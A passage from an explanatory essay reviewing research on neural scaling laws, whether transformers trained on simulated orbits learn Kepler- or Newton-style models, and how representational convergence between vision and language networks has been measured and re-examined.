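Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this to how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower the rate as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for runs of every length, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had fallen much.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the old result and then changed the set-up step by step. On one collection of web text, the exponent for the best model size fell like this:

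| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to that of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, with no fall in learning rate | 0.50 |

(Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 themselves before a correction brought it down to 0.73.)

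The three faults that mattered distorted the results most for small models, which changed the slope of the fitted line. Leaving the last layer out of the count understated the computation by about 10 per cent for the larger models but by about 90 per cent for the smallest. The warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises, lasted for 1.6 billion tokens, so small models had to train on more text than was optimal for their compute budget just to get past it. Every model also updated its parameters only once per half a million tokens, which gave the small ones a few hundred updates in total.

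Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, but it moved the exponent by only 0.03. Like Carnot, they had a good rule and a mostly wrong explanation for it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) also found that the loss formula they published for one of their three estimates does not fit their data, as far as outsiders could reconstruct that data. Other groups have still confirmed that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate.

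Researchers found all these faults by experiment, without a theory of why scaling laws hold, which helps the case for using a regularity first and explaining it later. But the faults also show how weak an internal check can be. Kaplan and colleagues had derived their exponent a second time, from another formula they had fitted, and got 0.71. This seemed to confirm 0.73, but both came from training runs with the same faults. Any trend that compares small networks with large ones could have this problem, including the claim that representations converge as networks become more capable.

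### Good for loss, poor for particular tasks

Scaling laws work best for predicting the loss of models that share a design, a training method and a source of text. Kaplan and colleagues measured their models' loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on. It was slightly higher than the loss on text from the training source, but the two fell almost in parallel as the models grew.

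People who use a model care more about what it can do than about its loss, but what it can do is much harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores relate to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

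A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden jump in task performance. Suppose a model solves a problem only if it gets ten tokens in a row right. If it gets each token right half the time, it solves about one problem in a thousand. At 80 per cent accuracy per token it solves 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it solves 60 per cent. Someone who had tested only the weakest model would see no sign of the later improvement. Researchers can remove some of these jumps by scoring the task differently, but others remain.

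Changing the text used to measure models' loss can even reverse a conclusion about which training data is better. Researchers compare models trained on different collections of text by measuring their loss on some common text. When Lourie and colleagues compared two collections using a question-answering test called CoQA, which one seemed better depended on whether the common text was web text or computer code. On another test, one research group's models improved smoothly while another group's scores rose and fell, although both groups had used some of the same training text. The groups had set up the test differently, for example with different numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues' study covers only existing data from two projects, and better methods might make more tasks predictable. Researchers had already tried several, including more complicated curves and losses on the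 task itself. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still cites the study as evidence that reliable prediction remains a challenge.

More encouragingly, models that have learned from the same text and reached the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on this pattern to compare designs with little compute. The pattern can't be used to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has reached yet.

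The same study shows how easily researchers can miss an existing scaling law. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with different combinations of training settings and kept the best at each size. When they tried 4 combinations per size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise. It accurately predicted the loss of larger models, up to 268 million parameters, only when they tried 256. They warn that small errors still grow when people extrapolate.

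Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) put "laws" in quotation marks in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists. They explain that physical laws have centuries of precise evidence behind them, whereas a scaling exponent can change with how people process the data, and the formula itself may be an artefact of how they fit it.

This matters for convergence because a similarity score, like loss, is an average. If we can learn little about a particular ability from a falling loss, we may also learn little from a rising similarity score about whether two networks share a particular concept, such as deception.

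### An exponent from the statistics of text

People often say that nobody can explain scaling laws. This is out of date, since there are now several explanations, and the trouble is that they disagree. Earlier theories mostly covered simplified networks or artificial data. In February 2026 Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, published the first theory that predicts an exponent for modern language models on real text. It covers the case in which the amount of text limits the model, and it works like this:

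1. Tokens that are close together in a text are more strongly correlated than tokens far apart. For two tokens n places apart, the correlation falls roughly as n⁻ᵝ.
2. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√P. A model can learn a real correlation only if it is stronger than this, so it can use earlier tokens only up to some distance. That distance grows as P to the power 1/(2β).
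3. The more earlier tokens a model can use, the better it can predict the next one. With n of them, the best possible loss lies above the floor by an amount proportional to n⁻ᵞ.
4. Putting the distance from step 2 in place of n, the loss above the floor falls as P to the power −γ/(2β).

The exponent is therefore

α = γ/(2β)

and both β and γ describe the text.

They tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI, and on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. With ten times as much training text, a model should be able to use context 3.7 times as long, and its loss above the floor should fall by 35 per cent. For WikiText, γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94 give an exponent of 0.141. They then trained networks of several designs from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured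 losses fell at the predicted rates, within the margins of error, over most of the range they tested. The formula has no free parameters, so nobody could have masked an error by adjusting it to fit these curves.

Long sequences hardly ever repeat, so the researchers could not measure γ by counting words. They estimated it from the losses of trained networks, so the value could reflect the networks rather than the text. But networks of different designs gave nearly the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. A more serious limitation is scale. The models in these tests could use a few tens of earlier tokens, while the largest commercial models learn from trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

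The theory also indicates where the law should fail. It assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the tokens within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to be false for shallow networks, which should improve more slowly. The law should also fail when the distance in step 2 reaches the length of the longest passage the model can take in. Kaplan and colleagues had no way to work out such limits.

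Another derivation starts from Zipf's law, under which the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) proves that scaling laws follow from it under broad assumptions. But he notes that formulas of this type give exponents of about 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size, well above the 0.095 and 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Part of this gap may be due to the floor they left out.

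### A rival theory with fixed exponents

Both derivations trace the power law in the loss to power laws in the text. In January 2026 Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a power law can appear without them. They generated random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, and trained small language models to predict the next point in each walk. The loss followed a power law even though nothing in the data did, with average exponents of 0.75 for dataset size and 1.03 for model size.

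They then used increasingly realistic text, from text based only on which token tends to follow which to text written by a two-layer language model. The exponent for model size fell from 0.98 to 0.50, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. So a power law in the loss is not evidence of a power law in the data. Scaling laws can therefore arise in ways other than the one Cagnetta and colleagues describe, though this does not refute their account, because they measured the power laws in their texts directly.

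Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, went further in June. They argue that the exponents are the same for nearly all current language models, whatever the text:

L = c₁/∛D + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

Here m is the width of the network, or how many numbers it uses to represent a token in each layer, and ℓ is the number of layers. The cube root comes from softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the probabilities become more confident, softmax makes the corrections during training weaker. Width matters because networks squeeze more concepts into a representation than it has room for, and the concepts interfere less in a wider one. Depth matters because many layers do similar work, and their errors partly average out. The text and the details of the design affect only the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃.

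If this is right, it explains the rule behind Chinchilla:

1. The number of parameters is about 12m²ℓ. If width and depth grow in proportion, both are proportional to ∛N.
2. The loss above the floor is then a/∛N + b/∛D, where a and b are constants.
3. The budget fixes the product of N and D. Because both terms have the same exponent, the best choice keeps the ratio of D to N constant.
4. N and D therefore each grow as C⁰·⁵.

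The data fit this fairly well. When Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary in four models from the public Pythia family, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The original analysis of the Chinchilla experiments gave an exponent of 0.28 for the amount of text, and the replication gave 0.37. However, when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the exponents for text ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. Liu and Gore expect their formula to hold only for large, well-trained models, which could explain some of this spread. They present their view as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

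### Where the theories disagree

Liu and Gore accept that exponents between 0.14 and 0.19 match the early part of training, but they think the loss later falls faster, with an exponent near a third. They suggest that both theories could be right, because the statistics of the text may determine the exponent while a model's predictions are still vague, and softmax may determine it once the model is confident.

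Extrapolating the curve from a small experiment could badly mislead anyone planning a large training run if the exponent changes partway. Suppose lack of text is what limits a model, and its developer can collect a hundred times as much. With an exponent of 0.141, 52 per cent of the loss above the floor would remain, compared with only 22 per cent with an exponent of a third.

The theories also lead to different predictions when the developer changes something:

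| Change | Cagnetta and colleagues | Liu and Gore |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a different kind of text | The exponent changes with γ and β | The exponent stays at a third and the coefficients change |
| Use another deep design | The exponent stays the same if the network still learns fast enough | The exponents stay the same if the three causes still operate |
| Replace softmax | No change, if the network still learns fast enough | The exponent may change |
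| Train for longer on the same text | Little gain once the model has learned the correlations that stand out from chance | The loss may keep falling if the text is varied enough |

The first row would be the easiest to test. Researchers could choose two kinds of text with very different values of γ/(2β) and train on both until the models are confident. If the exponents remain different, Liu and Gore are wrong about universality. If both approach 1/3, the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues covers only the early stage. There is already some evidence that training methods can change the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues found that setting a network's starting values and learning rates differently raised the exponent for model size from about 0.35 to 0.5, but their networks had only two to four layers and they call the result preliminary.

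A developer who knew which theory was right could save much work. If the first is right, they could measure β and γ for a new kind of text and calculate the exponent before training a large model. If the second is right, they could keep the exponents and measure only the coefficients. Without knowing which is right, they have to train a new series of models each time and hope that the power law continues to hold for larger ones.

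Neither theory would help much with safety, because both are about average loss. Suppose one token in a million comes from an input on which the model does terribly, with a loss 20 higher than usual. This adds only 0.00002 to the average, far too little to see on a scaling curve.

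## Can a network predict orbits without having learned Newton's laws?

A low average error also doesn't show how a network makes its predictions. It could find a planet's next position by continuing an ellipse, as Kepler did, or by calculating the star's pull, as Newton did, and the answer would be almost the same. Researchers have trained networks on simulated orbits to find out which method the networks learn.

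### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and chose orbits shaped like those of known planets around other stars. They ignored the pull of the planets on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. The network received positions at intervals of a week or six months, but no masses or forces, and had to predict the next positions. It had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens.

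The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen before. R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect. One step ahead, the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### Testing how the network generalises

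Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends only on the present state of the system, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network generalised from this state, so they devised the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. The probe works like this:

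1. Make up a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a weighted sum of the masses, positions and velocities, and calculate it for 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means training it a little further until it gives the new quantity.
3. Record the copy's answers for other inputs.
4. Do this for 100 different quantities, starting from the original network each time.
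5. For many pairs of inputs, check how far apart the copies' answers are. Compare this with an oracle, a simple model that learns from the same examples but receives the true state directly.

The copies' answers don't have to be correct, because 100 examples are consistent with many generalisations. But if the network generalises from the state, its copies should give similar answers for the pairs that the oracle treats as similar. Instead, they often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

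Networks trained on the board game Othello gave a clue about what networks learn instead. One transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time, but when fine-tuned on new tasks it tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal next moves, which were all it needed to know about a board to predict legal moves.

However, the probe can miss things a network has learned. In Othello, the trained transformer scored no better on the probe than an untrained one, but when both learned to tell which player had more pieces, the trained one was right 96 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75 per cent.

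### Five samples, five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network could predict the force. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, using the correct force at 1 per cent of the points, and had it predict the rest. The predictions were poor, although every force points at the Sun. A control model that received the true state did well by averaging the forces at the two most similar labelled points. The labels were therefore enough for a model that compared points by their state.

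In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the data, to five samples of 1,000 predictions each. The right formula is Newton's m₁m₂/r², for masses m₁ and m₂ a distance r apart.

| Sample | Formula for the network's predictions, up to a constant factor |
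|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't even contain the distance. For the control model, the search found the right formula in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This conclusion probably reads too much into the formulas, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set. More likely, no short formula describes the network's predictions, and for each sample the search found a different formula that happened to fit.

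A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so nobody could work out the strength of the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by adding two correct forces from every test system to the training data, which left only the change with distance to be predicted. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again gave an incorrect law, m₁/eʳ.

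They also tested the language models OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions in five solar systems and ten force values per system, which the prompt did not identify as forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining points were poor, although their training text contained plenty of physics. Those models are now out of date, and Vafa did not claim that AI could never do better. He described the question in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) as "It's just, have they done it so far?"

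### Why the network had a poor map of space

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to three design choices: how the network received positions, how it handled its own errors, and how far back its input extended.

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Each token has its own list of numbers, which is random before training, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than distant ones. The network has to learn from examples which bins are close together.

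Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's true position from a weighted sum of the numbers the trained network stores for its token. The best attempt had an R² of about 0.86, which across the simulated range means a typical error of about 11 times Earth's distance from the Sun, more than Saturn's distance. In the recovered positions, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that without accurate distances, the network could not work out a force that depends on distance. However, they tested only the numbers stored for each token, and later layers presumably recovered finer detail, since the network's predictions were so accurate.

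Using fewer bins gave a better map. In small experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V¹·³³/D¹·¹⁵

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. This is another scaling law found by measurement, and improvement slowed markedly when they used much more data. Very few bins also make the predictions coarse.

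### Adding noise to the past

A network that receives coordinates as ordinary numbers doesn't need to learn a map, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse than sorting the coordinates into bins. Liu and colleagues explained that the network uses its own predictions as input for the next ones, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Bins limit this growth because every prediction has to be one of a fixed set of values.

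To fix this, they added random noise to the past positions during training but still required the network to predict the exact next position, so it learned to correct for errors in its input. A moderate amount of noise worked best. With that amount, the network predicted orbits better than networks using bins, regardless of the amount of training data.

### Ellipses or forces

Even after these repairs, the network did not calculate with forces as Newton did. This depended on its context, which is the number of past positions it can use. Newton's method needs only two if the star's mass is known. If a planet was at r₀ one step ago and is at r₁ now, its next position is roughly

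r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)²

where Δt is the time between steps and a is the acceleration due to the star's pull. The terms 2r₁ − r₀ continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the star. With Kepler's method, one instead fits an ellipse to all the past positions and continues along it.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with different contexts and examined them with linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers gives a particular quantity. They looked for the lengths and direction of the ellipse, and for the force:

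| Context | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Results for networks with intermediate context lengths fell in between. Networks with longer contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have selected one that used Kepler's method.

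The repair has not been shown to work on the original problem, because Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, stars had between half and five times the Sun's mass, so the same two positions could be followed by different third positions. A network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly the star pulls.

Linear probes also provide limited evidence, because a network can contain a quantity without using it. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) reports that even untrained networks can contain a quantity that correlates with a pendulum's energy at up to 0.908. An R² of about 0.9 for the force in an ellipse-fitting network may therefore be weak evidence that the network uses the force.

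Bao got better evidence by intervening inside the networks. Three networks trained separately on videos of a pendulum each contained a nearly constant quantity that correlated with energy at about 0.97. This quantity drifted when the networks predicted many steps ahead, and correcting the drift reduced their errors by about 3 per cent. Random corrections usually increased the errors, although in one network a few of them worked better than correcting the drift. Liu and colleagues did not change the force or the ellipse represented inside their networks to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

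### Did later experiments find the same?

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closest to repeating the experiment of Vafa and colleagues. They used transformers of about the same size and 7,000 bins, but only 100,000 orbits. They then fine-tuned each network on 25 forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 for a perfect direction and 0 for a right angle. The plain network averaged 0.337, as if every force were about 70 degrees off. A version that used positions relative to the star, and had extra training on how its representation of a planet changes over time, reached 0.544, or about 57 degrees. Each figure comes from one training run. The test was also hard, because its stars were about a hundred times heavier than any in the original training data.

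Christou and colleagues added a component that calculates distances and relative motions between bodies. This cut the error in predicted positions by about two thirds, but the planet's acceleration remained almost impossible to read from the network's internal numbers. With extra training on forces, the plain network's average squared prediction error rose from 1.1 to 4.9, although results varied greatly between runs. Extra training on angular momentum, whose constancy is the modern form of Kepler's area rule, reduced the error to 0.14.

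A similar gap appears outside astronomy. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole. Some scored well even though their internal predictions were inaccurate after a few steps. In one of these systems, other parts had been making up for the bad predictions. When the researchers made that system plan with its internal predictions alone, its scores fell sharply on two of the three tasks it had learned from images.

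### What could convergence between such networks mean?

Networks with different internal models can predict orbits accurately, and even the length of a network's context can determine which model it learns. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post from February 2026, Liu writes that "world models are not unique". If networks have only one task, many internal models may do it equally well. Liu considers the ellipse-fitting model valid, which is fair as long as the planets follow ellipses. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a network that works with forces could handle conditions far outside its training, but they did not test this.

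These experiments do not show that networks can't learn Newton's laws. The networks were small and mostly learned about a single kind of motion. Vafa and colleagues mention that Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation in 2023 from a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared the representations of separately trained networks, so they did not measure convergence. But their results suggest a reason to be careful with such measurements. Ten networks with long contexts would probably all learn to fit ellipses, and a high similarity score would then mean that they agreed on Kepler's method, not that they had all found the underlying law. The agreement might end if a developer shortened one network's context.

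Training on more varied tasks might reduce this problem. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by number. Networks trained on one kind of question, such as distances or angles, arranged the cities quite differently from one another. Networks trained on two or three kinds arranged them much more similarly, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in some layers, even when they had no kind of question in common. This supports the idea of Huh and colleagues that the more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations will work, though all of Park's networks shared one design. Researchers could try the same with orbits by also training networks on planets that pull on one another, then checking whether the networks still settle on ellipses.

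## How exact and how general is the convergence measured so far?

We know which quantities Kepler's third law relates, how accurate it is and where it applies. For convergence, the corresponding questions are what two networks share, how closely they agree on it, and for which networks and inputs they agree. Researchers have revised nearly all of the answers since 2024.

### The measurements of 2024

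Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision networks, which differed in design, training data and objective, on 19 image-classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if a network reached at least 80 per cent of the best network's score. They then compared the networks' representations of 1,000 photographs of places, using each photograph's ten nearest neighbours. Networks that solved many tasks resembled one another more than networks that solved few did.

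To compare vision with language, they used 1,024 of the captioned Wikipedia pictures, again with ten nearest neighbours. Nobody knew which layers should match, so they compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision networks. The highest score, 0.16, means the two networks shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Chance would give a score of 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

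"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses neighbour overlap as its main measure, partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between networks of the same kind. The paper argues that CKA is too strict because it also counts how similar a network finds unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. This argument is sensible, and the paper reports results for several other measures, but its main measure was still chosen after another had failed to show the pattern clearly. It also averages each language model's activations over all the tokens of a caption, because the last token alone gave no strong sign of alignment.

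### How much of a score is chance?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger and colleagues describe two ways in which larger networks can score higher by chance. One is width. If two networks' lists are matched at random, their average CKA is

√(P₁P₂)/(n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and P₁ and P₂ are the networks' effective dimensions, roughly the number of independent directions in which their lists vary. With 1,024 inputs, two networks with effective dimensions of 100 score about 0.10 by chance. If the dimensions are 400, they score 0.39. Neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width.

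Depth can also inflate the scores. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144, even if all the scores are noise. Since larger networks tend to be wider and deeper, raw scores could rise with size without any real convergence.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a shuffling test:

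1. Compare the two networks on correctly matched pictures and captions, and keep the highest score over all pairs of layers. Call it s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture goes with a random one, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold c that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
4. The corrected score is (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c.

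A perfect match still scores 1 after this correction, and a match no better than chance scores 0.

They applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the same 1,024 pictures as Huh and colleagues. The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after the correction, so the networks matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Videos with captions gave a similar result, although only the larger video networks showed a clear trend.

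### What happens with more pictures

In a pool of 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the pool contains only two cars, both networks will probably match them, even if the networks represent cars differently. In a pool of millions, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision network, but a caption that names the same model of car for a language model.

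In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the overlap depends on pool size by keeping the original 1,024 pictures and finding their neighbours in increasingly large pools. For one vision network and one language model, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the pool grew from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap of the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the matches they inspected in the larger pools were near-duplicates they had failed to remove. Pairs of networks of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large pools, so large pools do not make agreement impossible.

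When Koepke and colleagues instead set the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the pictures in the pool, the overlap stayed about the same as the pool grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is already about 1 per cent, so they conclude that the 2024 study had measured agreement about broad categories. Better language models also agreed more with vision models when the researchers used 1 per cent of a million pictures as neighbours, but not when they used only the ten nearest.

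Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly a change of scale, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger pool. Koepke and colleagues would agree with most of this, and the two groups differ mainly in what they make of it. Shi and colleagues also measured how fast the overlap falls, using pools of 256 to 16,384 pictures. These are the typical losses each time the pool doubles:

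| Pair of networks | Loss of overlap per doubling |
|---|---|
| Vision and language | 33% |
| Two vision networks | 14% |
| One language model trained from two random starts | under 1% |
| Chance | 50% |

If the overlap between vision and language networks always fell by a third when the pool of pictures doubled, Koepke and colleagues should have found an overlap of about 0.0006 with 15 million pictures. They found 0.008, about fourteen times as much. Different pictures, different networks and the leftover duplicates could all contribute to the difference. Nobody can yet calculate the overlap in one pool from the overlap measured in another.

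The overlap also does not seem to keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original measurement with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models' overlap with vision networks levelled off instead of following the older models' trend. The trend partly continued when they used two measures closer to plain text prediction. They did not test whether improving the vision networks at the same time would raise the overlap, which it might have.

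Some of the disagreement arises because short captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues had already found that more detailed captions raised the overlap. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250. Even then, they found that vision and language networks agreed less than two vision networks did. When they compared how networks ranked all the distances between pictures, the agreement between vision and language was 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision networks. With CKA, which depends mostly on a few broad differences between pictures, it was 83 to 92 per cent.

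### Could the correction hide a real trend?

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues argued that the shuffling test may have removed a real trend in CKA. The threshold c tends to come from the layers with the highest effective dimension, and these need not be the layers where the two networks match best. Suppose a small language model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, which gives a corrected score of 0.375. A larger model might have a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, which gives 0.20. The raw score has gone up and the corrected score has gone down, although the layers that match may be more alike than before. (These numbers are made up.)

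They tested four families of language models. The trend here is the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision networks, so it is 1 if larger models always score higher:

| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. Global convergence may therefore be real after all, but the evidence is weak. Two of the families, LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, had only three model sizes each, and three values in random order will be ascending one time in six.

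More worryingly, they also found that whether similarity rises or falls with model size can depend on a technical choice that most people who cite the hypothesis probably don't know about. Huh and colleagues had clipped the most extreme numbers in each representation before comparing networks, because a few huge values can swamp the rest. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, both scores rose with model size when the values were clipped, with trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, but fell without clipping, with trends of −1.00 and −0.92. This result covers only one model family at one depth.

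### Shared neighbours, different distances

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap considers only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies had not separated these two differences. The paper uses the minimum spanning tree to compare networks across the whole set of inputs while still ignoring exact distances. This tree is the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length. For 1,024 inputs, each network's tree has 1,023 links, and one can count how many links two trees share.

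For the same 204 pairs of networks, tree overlap generally increased with model size, as neighbour overlap did, and this remained true after the shuffling correction. You and colleagues then required the networks to agree on distances too. They gave each shared link the weight

exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)|/τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two networks, after adjusting for their overall scale, and τ sets how much disagreement to tolerate.

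| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

These figures are roughly what one would get if the two networks' distances differed by 15 to 20 per cent on average, even for shared neighbours. The trend with model size also flattened as the researchers required closer agreement. They found the same pattern in captioned videos.

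Overlap between minimum spanning trees is weaker evidence of shared global structure than it looks, because it mostly measures nearest-neighbour overlap again. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language networks shared. The networks also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this sharing grows with model size.

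### More alike before training

All these studies compared trained networks, but networks of similar design could resemble one another before they have learned anything. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, checked this with 14 language models from eight families. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and compared the representations at the last token of each problem. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained versions of the same models with random weights. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

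Usama and Chang conclude that the models start out alike because of their shared design, and that training makes them less alike. The shuffling test could not have shown this, because it tests only whether two networks' representations are related at all, and two untrained networks that read the same text will usually preserve some of its structure. Usama and Chang tested only language models. Shared design is probably a smaller problem when one network receives a picture and the other its caption, because the two inputs have little in common until the networks learn what they mean.

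They also sorted the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them:

| Problems | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (0 to 4 models correct) | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Easy (10 to 14 models correct) | 0.830 | 0.584 |

This doesn't fit the Platonic Representation Hypothesis well. If networks become alike because they all model reality well, they should be most alike on the problems they get right. Mathematics did fit the hypothesis, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result and have not tested it. For the other subjects, they suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a problem they can't solve, which reduces the differences between them.

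The models were also much more alike in their earlier layers than in their later ones. Usama and Chang divided each network at the layer where they could first predict, better than chance, whether its answer would be right. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

The CKA values are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang did not correct them by shuffling. The chance level could be high, since there were only 201 hard and 224 easy problems, while each list contained thousands of numbers. This may partly explain why trained models scored 0.612 on all 800 problems but over 0.8 on both the hard and easy groups. The comparison between hard and easy problems is more trustworthy, because the groups were about the same size and neighbour overlap gave the same result.

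### Thermometers that disagreed

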